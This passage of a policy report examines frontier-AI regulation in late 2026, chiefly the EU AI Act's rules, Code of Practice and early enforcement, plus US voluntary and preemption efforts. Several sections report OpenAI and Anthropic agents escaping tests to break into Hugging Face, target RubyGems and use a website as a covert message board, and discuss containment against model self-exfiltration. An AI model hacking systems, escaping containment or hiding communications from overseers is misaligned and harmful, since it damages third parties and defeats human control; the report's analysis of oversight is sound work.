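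This argument has some merit, because the companies know far more about their models than officials do and can change an internal control much faster than Congress can amend a statute. Ferguson's worry about smaller rivals is less convincing when applied to the laws states have passed, because those laws exempt smaller companies from the heavier duties.

Clayton cites the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission as models of risk management through dialogue. But banks and brokers talk to those regulators knowing that the regulators can issue binding orders and impose penalties, which the Force cannot do. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, says the Force lacks a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer questions whether it will be more than a public-relations exercise. Senator Bernie Sanders had called the June order voluntary and almost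 useless for protecting Americans, according to California Insider.

Two of the signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI, also want more than the Accord. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November their leaders separately called for tighter guardrails and pointed to their own recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of their safety standards. The pauses are evidence that self-policing can delay a model, though a company that pauses alone may lose customers to one that doesn't.

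### What would count as evidence by February 2027

If all six companies announce on 31 December that they have a safety team and an auditor, that will be weak evidence of change, because many AI developers already had internal safety teams and a company can hire an auditor without letting it see much. The evidence would be stronger if the companies named their auditors, gave them access to unreleased models and training runs, and let them publish findings the companies disliked. The standards due in January should be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether a company has broken them.

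The best evidence would be a decision that the Accord changed. For example, an auditor might find a flaw in a test environment, and the board committee might stop the tests until the company fixed it. Before September, OpenAI's safety committee could already delay models, so a similar decision there would be weaker evidence of the Accord's effect than one at Meta or SpaceX.

It would be harder to tell whether the Accord had made companies report incidents faster. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the Accord's first deadline, and the FTC's inquiry and California's lawsuit also give companies reason to report promptly. A lack of reports that January would be weak evidence that no incidents had occurred, because OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered some of their models' break-ins long after they happened.

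The White House's response to a missed deadline would also be informative. Publicly naming the company and withholding something it wanted, such as a federal contract, would give other companies a reason to take the deadlines seriously, while doing nothing would show them that they could miss the next one.

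## How the EU's rules for frontier models work

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can keep a frontier model off the European market under a law written for AI, whereas US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had to rely on a broad reading of an export law to take Fable 5 offline. The Commission can also require the developer to give inspectors access to the model, including its weights.

The EU's AI Act sets out broad duties, and other documents supply most of the detail. Article 55 lists the special duties of frontier developers in a few lines, and a 40-page chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet them. The Commission has also issued guidelines on how it interprets the Act, but these don't bind the courts.

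European standards bodies may eventually add technical rules called "harmonised standards", which they write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the duties that standard covers. The Code offers less, because following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examines draft standards that mostly concern AI systems, the products that companies build on top of models. The Code is the most detailed guide available for frontier models.

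National authorities and the Commission share enforcement of the AI Act (Marcelin 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). But only the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph 2026) contrasts this with the EU's data-protection law, which 27 national authorities have enforced slowly and inconsistently.

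### Which models the strictest rules cover

The strictest rules apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Article 51, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, includes a model in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Since such capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that any model above the 10^25 threshold has them. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes this threshold as under review.

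The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the criteria, which include the model's size and the quality or size of its training data. The Commission could therefore act against a dangerous model that took little computation to train, whereas California would need a new statute to do so.

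Article 52, as printed in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the test or "it becomes known that it will be met". Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the Commission could learn about a model months before its release. President Biden's reporting rule, since revoked, gave the US government similar early notice.

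The developer can contest the presumption, but must show from the model's actual capabilities that it poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The burden of proof is on the developer, which knows much more about the model than the Commission does.

### The duties in the Act itself

Article 53 applies to providers of all general-purpose models, including those much smaller than frontier models. They must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk, so a frontier developer that publishes its weights must still meet them.

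Article 55, in the Future of Life Institute's annotated text, adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, release or use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
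- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The EU's "systemic risk" is much broader than California's "catastrophic risk". It covers large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model that helped someone manipulate an election could pose a systemic risk even if nobody was injured.

Article 55 sets no deadlines, doesn't define how much risk is too much, and doesn't require a developer to get approval before releasing a model.

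### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters explain the duties in Article 53, and the safety and security chapter explains those in Article 55. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) first requires a company to write a framework, as SB 53 does. The company must always cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others. For each of the four, the company defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one the model has not yet reached, and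 describes the safeguards needed at each tier. The company also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far, which gives the AI Office a forecast.

The developer still sets its own thresholds, as it does in California, but it must justify how the resulting tiers keep the risk acceptable. It must also add a safety margin in case its tests have underestimated the model or its safeguards fail. The developer must approve the framework internally at least two weeks before it releases the model, and send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of that approval.

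#### The decision to proceed

Under the Code, a signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or soon won't be, the signatory must fix the problem before continuing. This can mean strengthening safeguards, narrowing the release or withdrawing the model, and then assessing the risks again.

This commitment is stronger than anything in SB 53, because it covers development as well as release. A signatory that found an unacceptable risk halfway through training would have to deal with it before continuing. The commitment is weaker than it could be because each company decides for itself whether a risk is unacceptable. OpenAI's May 2026 framework doesn't promise to stop developing a model with "critical" capabilities, so OpenAI evidently doesn't think the Code requires that promise.

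#### The model report

The company explains its decision in a model report, which sets out why the risks are acceptable and what could make that conclusion wrong. The report contains all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can check the company's interpretation. It also describes how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

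Companies must send the AI Office the report by the day they release the model. The Office can let a company acting in good faith send the full version up to 15 business days later if the company provides an interim report without delay. The Office may therefore have no time to study the report before the public can use the model. Companies must update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions, and sooner if an incident or near miss undermines their reasoning.

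Companies may redact the report to the AI Office only where national-security law requires it, so the Office sees much more than California's public does. Under that exception, if the National Security Agency tests an American developer's model against its classified benchmarks, the developer may have to withhold the results from the Commission.

#### Outside evaluators

Both the company's own staff and independent evaluators must test the model. The independent evaluators can't depend on the company financially or fall under its control, and they should have access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, where one exists. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Unlike Illinois's auditors, who will check a company's compliance, the Code's evaluators examine what the model can do.

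A company may skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is no riskier than one already assessed, or than one that was released before the Code existed and that there is no reason to think unsafe. The second is when the company searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, as long as it takes the extra uncertainty into account. Christoph describes the pool of people qualified to assess frontier models as very thin, so companies may have a genuine reason to use the second exception.

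After release, the company must give some outside researchers free access to the model. It may not retaliate against them for publishing what they find, and it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

#### Incidents and security

The Code turns "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines, which run from the day the company learns that its model was involved. The company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

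| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

New York's 72-hour limit is shorter than all of these EU deadlines except the first. But the EU's list includes cyberattacks that injure nobody, which California's definition mostly excludes. Under the EU's rules, a company must send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

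The security measures must protect a model's weights from attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months on a budget of up to €1 million. They must also protect against insiders, which under the Code include AI models. A company is expected to keep models in isolated environments so that they can't copy their own weights and escape.

### Who signed, and what the others must do

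About 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, according to Kroet (2025). A September 2026 version of the Commission's list, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, includes 21 companies that signed the whole Code, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. None of the leading Chinese developers, such as Alibaba or Moonshot AI, is on it.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and said that it "supports AI safety" (The Standard, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*). xAI has to show in some other way that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright.

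Meta refused to sign any part of the Code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act requires. If Meta offers a frontier model in Europe, it still has every duty in Articles 53 and 55. It must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", and no detailed document sets out what will be adequate.

A company can sign the code of practice at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission encourages companies to sign by treating signatories better. Christoph notes that the Commission promises in its guidelines to place more trust in signatories, while companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information and have to answer in more detail. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that signatories expect smaller fines. The US government accused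 the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The Commission does put pressure on them, but the accusation is overstated, because Meta declined to sign and kept its right to sell in Europe.

### What the AI Office can order

The AI Office can start by demanding documents and information under Article 91. A company can be fined just for refusing (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission has already requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic.

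The AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, or appoint independent experts to do it, if the documents are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July 2026, sets detailed rules for these evaluations. The Commission can ask for source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. CAISI, by contrast, tests American models only if their developers agree.

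Article 93 covers what happens next. The Commission can "request" that a provider:

- comply with its duties on documentation, copyright and cooperation;
- mitigate a risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

Companies effectively have to comply with these requests, because the Commission can fine a company that ignores one. A company under investigation can instead offer commitments to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often change their conduct without a formal finding that they broke the rules.

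The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that this would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, while SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently and give it at least 21 days to respond in writing to the preliminary findings. The company can then ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine, whereas US law exempts the Commerce Department's export orders from the usual judicial review.

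A full procedure could take longer than the model's commercial life. In urgent cases, the July rules allow the Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and the evidence must show, at first sight, a breach of the Act.

This may be the Commission's most useful power over a new model, but it is open to challenge. The July rules rest on articles of the Act that authorise the Commission to set out arrangements for evaluations and procedures for fines. A company could argue that a power to block a release is more than a procedure, and that only the EU's legislators could create it. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model's availability, so the rules only allow it to act sooner.

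None of these provisions expressly lets the Commission halt a training run. The Commission might try to order a pause in training to mitigate a systemic risk, but a company training a model in the United States could dispute that. The Commission's practical threat would still be to fine the company or exclude its models from Europe.

### Foreign developers and unreleased models

A foreign developer can place a model on the EU market, and so come under the Act, without selling it directly. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, the rules also apply when a company builds a model into a product, or uses it internally for work that is essential to providing a service to others or that affects the rights of people in the EU. A business that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases.

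The harder question is what the Act requires for models that a developer has not released. Two exemptions matter here:

- Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model so as to exclude those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".
- Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. It does not exclude testing in real-world conditions.

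IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* concludes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. On this reading, a prototype that its developer never meant to release would be outside the rules, however capable it was.

Other parts of the Act suggest that supervision begins before a model's release. Article 55 requires a provider to deal with risks from a model's development, and Article 52 can require notice before training is complete. Both would achieve little if every duty began at release. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, exempts certain models that companies use only internally, but the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

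These provisions are easiest to reconcile when a company intends to sell the model. The company must manage the risks while building it, and the AI Office can later ask how it did so. The exemptions are much stronger for a prototype that will never reach the market, because a recital can guide the interpretation of an article but can't override it.

A signatory's promises are broader, since the Code covers models that a company is developing or using as well as those it sells. That may not help the AI Office much, because the Code is a way of showing compliance with the Act. If the Act doesn't apply to a prototype, the Commission would struggle to fine a company for breaking the Code alone.

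### Older models and the 2026 Omnibus

Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* gives 2026 as the start of enforcement for new models and 2027 for existing ones. The delay covers GPT-4 and other models from that time, but not models released in 2026. Developers replace models so often that many of the older ones may be off the market before the deadline.

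In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. The law is best known for postponing the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It did not change the core rules for frontier models. The Commission's online edition of the Act marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and none are in Articles 51, 53, 92 or 93.

The Omnibus may still affect frontier supervision indirectly. While the EU institutions were negotiating it, Christoph noted that the proposal made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, and of AI systems built into very large online platforms. The AI Office would then have many more products to supervise with the same staff.

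### Vague duties, industry influence and burden

The Act relies heavily on words such as "adequate", "appropriate" and "state of the art", and companies complain that they can't tell in advance what these words require. The problem is especially clear for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

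Precise rules would also have a drawback, because a test written into the Act in 2024 would already be out of date. The Code reduces the uncertainty for its signatories by giving them deadlines and procedures. But it still leaves some vagueness, which can help a company. To fine a developer for inadequate mitigation, the Commission has to show that a careful company would have done more, which is difficult when there is little agreement about what works.

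Another complaint is that the companies had too much influence over the Code. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) shows that the drafters took comments through a survey and workshops held for providers, so the companies had their own channel for comments. Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently.

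The chairs reply, in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, that they were independent experts appointed by the Commission to lead the drafting. The final text partly supports both sides. It includes outside evaluation and unredacted reports, which companies would not have written into rules for themselves, but it lets them decide how much risk is acceptable, which is the most important decision. The drafters also could hardly have avoided consulting the companies, which know the most about how to test these models.

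The US government and some developers object to the burden the rules impose. Much of the Code, however, resembles what the leading companies were already doing. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the safety measures in the third draft with companies' published policies in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, and found precedents at several companies for most of them. A published policy doesn't prove that a company follows it, so the Code may be more of a burden than this comparison suggests. Smaller companies can submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help.

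The rules also burden the AI Office, which has to read long technical reports, question companies that know more than it does, and find experts who can test the models. Christoph describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

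## How the EU has enforced its rules so far

In the first four months of its new powers, the European Commission asked AI companies many questions but did not punish any of them. By 4 December 2026, it had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins but had not announced formal proceedings against either company.

### The requests for information

The Commission's powers to investigate and fine began on 2 August. Two days earlier, officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the incidents before making them public. The officials left open whether to follow up formally, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

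The first formal requests went out in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but some must have gone out earlier, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported them on 26 August. Mondaq describes two sets:

- One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models. It asked how they secure their models, how they use independent evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. The Commission did not publish the recipients' names.
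- The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. It concerned transparency and copyright.

Most of the companies that the Commission contacted were not asked about dangerous capabilities. Missing summaries were an easy place to start, because anyone can check whether a company has published one. A company that gives misleading answers risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks its safety duties.

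What happened in October is less clear, because reports from that month may partly describe the August requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays Euronews' account that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily and that the Office found them insufficient. On the same day, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in Dublin that the Office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The August requests covered the same subjects.

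Virkkunen was more specific in November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were responsible. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* says the replies arrived on 24 November.

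### Incidents that OpenAI did not report

The AI Office had to ask such basic questions because, as Virkkunen admitted, it had no overall picture. It had received some incident reports and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

One of the unreported cases involved RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other findings. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI had formally notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in, but not of the RubyGems incident or of its agents' use of a German-language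 website as a message board.

It is uncertain whether OpenAI broke the law by not reporting these incidents. Euractiv notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. The Hugging Face incident was the worst of OpenAI's known incidents, so the company may be reading the duty narrowly. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

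The Commission can also learn of violations from whistleblowers and from businesses that build products on a developer's model. It launched a confidential tool for whistleblowers just before enforcement began, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The businesses can file complaints with the AI Office, but they are unlikely to see what happens in the developer's internal tests.

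### The report of formal proceedings

In early December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month but might wait until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent both companies requests for information and was assessing their replies.

In October, Punto Informatico went further than the Commission had by describing the requests as the start of an investigation. Requests can lead to formal proceedings, but the Commission also uses them to decide whether proceedings are justified. Virkkunen said in November that the first step is always a request and that opening an investigation is possible.

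Proceedings in December or January would still be fairly early. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigned for active enforcement, said before August that the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years. Opening a case would not mean that either company had broken the law.

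### Whether the Act covers a model under test

Any case over the break-ins would have to deal with the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission and its officials have explained their position in different ways:

- The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement.
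- Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the law can apply "starting from the testing phase" if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*.
- An unnamed official, whom Punto Informatico quotes, said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. But if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face, the Act becomes applicable.

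Which explanation is right affects what the Commission could punish. If the duties apply from pre-training onwards, a developer could break the law by running a badly secured test even if nothing escaped. If the Act becomes applicable only once a model has escaped, the Commission would find it hard to punish the developer for careless preparation. It could more easily object to a poor response or a failure to report the incident.

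#### The objection from product law

Lawyers who doubt the Commission's reading say that the Act regulates products. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is built around concepts such as "placing on the market" and "putting into service". A company does neither when it loses control of a prototype. Gori sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

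Four members of the European Parliament also say that current rules don't cover research, testing or development. One of them is Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act. The Commission rejects their claim. The four were complaining about the EU's decision to drop planned AI liability rules, so they had a reason to emphasise gaps in the existing law. Still, OpenAI or Anthropic could make the same argument in court, and Benifei's support for it is awkward for the Commission.

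The practical argument for the official's theory is that, without it, a developer could keep its most dangerous model off the market and have no obligations to the EU, even while that model attacked European companies. But the exemption has no exception for accidents, though it does exclude testing in real-world conditions. The Commission might argue that a test falls into that category once the model reaches live systems. A court could find, however, that the phrase covers only deliberate trials, which neither company intended.

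*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that scientists may be liable under the Act when they publish their work on platforms such as GitHub or Hugging Face, so calling something research does not always protect it. This offers limited support for a narrow reading of the exemption, because OpenAI, unlike those scientists, did not choose to release its prototype.

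The Commission would also need evidence of an effect on the EU market. Hugging Face is an American platform, and the known victims were in several countries. This is probably one reason the November questions included one about which incidents had happened in Europe.

#### The theory of failed risk assessment

Bloomberg's sources described another possible case, in which the Commission would treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic already provide models with systemic risk in Europe, so Article 55 requires them to manage the risks of developing those models. The Commission could argue that they failed to do so when they gave models hacking tasks in insecure environments.

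This theory would let the Commission challenge what the companies did before the models escaped, without having to treat an escape as a kind of release. It works best for models that are also products, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, which both went to selected customers. If they were on the EU market when the tests took place, the exemption for work done before release would no longer cover them. OpenAI could reply that it had tested a version with weaker refusals that it never sold.

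The theory is much weaker for OpenAI's unreleased prototype, because the duty in the Act applies to a particular model and not to everything a company does. The Commission would have to show that the prototype's risks were also risks of developing a model that OpenAI sold. That may be possible if the prototype was a step towards a later product, but OpenAI says it never intended to release the prototype.

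OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, which suggests it thought the Act might apply to a test. A company may report an incident as a precaution, so the notice isn't an admission that the Act applies. The EU's Court of Justice could settle the question if the Commission fined the company and it challenged the fine, but that would probably take years.

Even if the Commission won, banning a model from the market might not achieve much. Harshvardhan Pandit, of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a provider can say it has shut down the model and is using a different one. He suggests that regulators could restrict models' access to the internet until the provider has fixed its safety problems. That would have helped in Anthropic's case, where the connection was open by mistake. OpenAI's models had no direct access, so a rule for them would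 need to require better containment.

### Staff, expertise and the scientific panel

The AI Office has few staff for the work it has taken on. In June 2026, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* put the total at 140. At the end of July, AP reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, yet The New Indian Express later put the Office's total at around 125. The sources may be counting different groups of staff. By any of these figures, only a minority of the Office can be working on frontier safety, and Benifei and Pandit both say it needs more people with technical expertise.

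A scientific panel partly makes up for this. On 1 June the Commission appointed 60 independent experts to it for renewable two-year terms. They include Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped write the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, and Herbosch, the legal scholar who doubts that future incidents will be reportable. The panel alerts the AI Office to systemic risks and advises it on how to classify and test models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about losses of control, humans' ability to monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves. Punto Informatico says the AI Office followed the panel's advice when it sent its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic.

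The panel can help the Office ask better questions and notice evasive answers. But most members have jobs in academia, and the panel can't replace a permanent team that tests each new model. It also can't order a company to do anything.

The Office has also had trouble getting access to models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but the Commission still had no access to Mythos after four or five meetings with Anthropic. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos, although Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. At that point, expertise and a good relationship with the developer helped more in getting access than the EU's legal powers, which had not yet taken effect.

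Virkkunen said in June that companies would have to provide access, where necessary, from August. That requirement works only if the developer is free to comply. According to The New Indian Express, the EU had to wait months to test Mythos after the American export-control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. If the Commerce Department forbade a transfer to foreigners and the Commission demanded access, the developer would have to disobey one of them. It would probably obey the US government, which can threaten criminal penalties and has authority over its headquarters and most of its computers.

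### American pressure on enforcement

The Trump administration objects to the EU's fines on American technology companies. In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Bloomberg says that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase the tension.

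An EU official told reporters anonymously that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology. The statement is credible because it doesn't flatter the official's employer, though one official may not speak for the whole Commission. The fine on Google shows that the Commission will sometimes act despite the risk of retaliation. There is no public evidence that American pressure has delayed a case under the AI Act, and the possible wait until January could reflect the time needed to read the companies' replies.

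The Commission may also find OpenAI and Anthropic politically easier targets than Google. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating both companies, and California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Virkkunen mentioned the American states' investigations when she discussed the EU's next steps. Trump can less easily call a European inquiry an attack on American business when American officials are asking similar questions.

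Dependence on American technology is a more lasting problem. Mythos was valuable for finding security flaws before attackers did, so the EU wanted to use it as well as inspect it. In July Virkkunen said that Europe could not rely only on foreign products for capabilities critical to its security, according to *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*. Until Europe has comparable models, banning an American one would also take it away from European companies that use it to defend themselves.

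### Models that arrived late or not at all

Developers have delayed or withheld AI products in the EU before. In 2023 Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU about two months after its release in most other countries, following questions from Ireland's data-protection regulator. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its multimodal Llama models in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 but did not offer it in the EU until about two months later.

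These cases show that a developer will tolerate a delay in Europe, or even withhold a product there, if it considers the legal risk too high. But they are poor evidence of how developers will respond to the AI Act's frontier rules, which did not take effect until August 2025. Data protection was the main issue for Bard and an important one for Meta. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since signed the Code of Practice, which suggests that they would rather accept the frontier rules than give up their European customers.

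Europe had difficulty getting access to Mythos, first because Anthropic limited access and then because of American export controls. European regulation had little to do with the difficulty. A European company could lose access to a frontier model because of a US government decision, even if the Commission had no objection to the model.

A developer that delays a European release loses sales but can keep training. It can also use the delay to bargain with the Commission, because European businesses fall behind competitors that already have the model. This leverage would be weaker if another company offered a good alternative, and a developer preparing to go public would have to explain the lost revenue to investors.

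### Whether EU rules change conduct elsewhere

Some of the EU's rules could affect a developer's conduct worldwide because companies train a model once and sell it in many places. A developer can switch off a feature for European users alone, but it can't easily secure a model's weights or contain a dangerous experiment only for Europe.

There is some evidence of such an effect. OpenAI wrote its safety framework of May 2026 with California's law and the EU's Code in mind. It also notified the EU of an attack that began in its internal tests and hit an American platform. In September, shortly after the revelations about RubyGems, it announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. The Commission had urged developers earlier that month to take reporting seriously. But OpenAI was also under pressure from American officials and its own employees, so it is impossible to say how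 much the EU contributed.

The evidence of changes to the models themselves is weaker. The Commission says its rules are working because companies have had to give information to regulators, but Regnier declined to provide details. The Commission also told Euractiv that it was in contact with leading developers about planned changes to how they align and control their models. Those talks could lead to safer testing in the United States, though the summer's break-ins also gave the companies their own reasons to make changes.

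The Commission has so far relied on persuasion to influence the pace of AI development. In September its president, Ursula von der Leyen, proposed talks with the leading laboratories on how to "pace" the technology, arguing that the AI Act puts Europe in a position to shape global efforts. The companies may well attend, since several of their leaders have supported the idea, but she would need American cooperation to hold them to any agreement.

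## Whether state AI laws can be overridden without Congress

President Trump wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI, but the Senate refused in 2025. That December he signed Executive Order 14365, which tells federal agencies to use their existing powers against state AI laws. A year later, as far as is publicly known, no court had struck down any of the three frontier laws and no agency had overridden one. The order's clearest effect has been on a Colorado law about discrimination, which the state rewrote before any judge ruled on it.

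### What the order told agencies to do

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) assigns most of the work to four agencies. *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (Axios, 2026) reported on 24 April that three of the main tasks were more than a month late.

| Task | Deadline | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: create a task force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | The department joined xAI's case against Colorado in April |
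| Commerce Department: publish a list of "onerous" state laws | 11 March 2026 | Not published by 24 April |
| Commerce Department: deny some broadband money to states on the list | 11 March 2026 | No conditions announced by 24 April |
| FTC: explain when federal consumer law displaces state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Proposed statement in July |
| Federal Communications Commission: consider a federal reporting standard for AI models | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list | Depends on the list |

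The order also asked White House advisers to recommend a statute, and they produced a four-page outline in March. The recommended statute had to leave in place state laws on child safety, data-center infrastructure and states' own use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the recommendation, so the task force can still challenge a state child-safety law.

The order suggests suing on the grounds that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it. It also allows suits against laws that the attorney general considers unlawful for any other reason. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) reads this as letting the Justice Department use any legal basis it can come up with. The department may need that freedom because there is little federal regulation of frontier AI.

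Two of the tasks could affect frontier AI laws directly. Commerce has to identify laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and disclosure is most of what SB 53 requires. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and communications networks, has to consider a reporting standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. If adopted, that standard would threaten SB 53 more than Commerce's list would.

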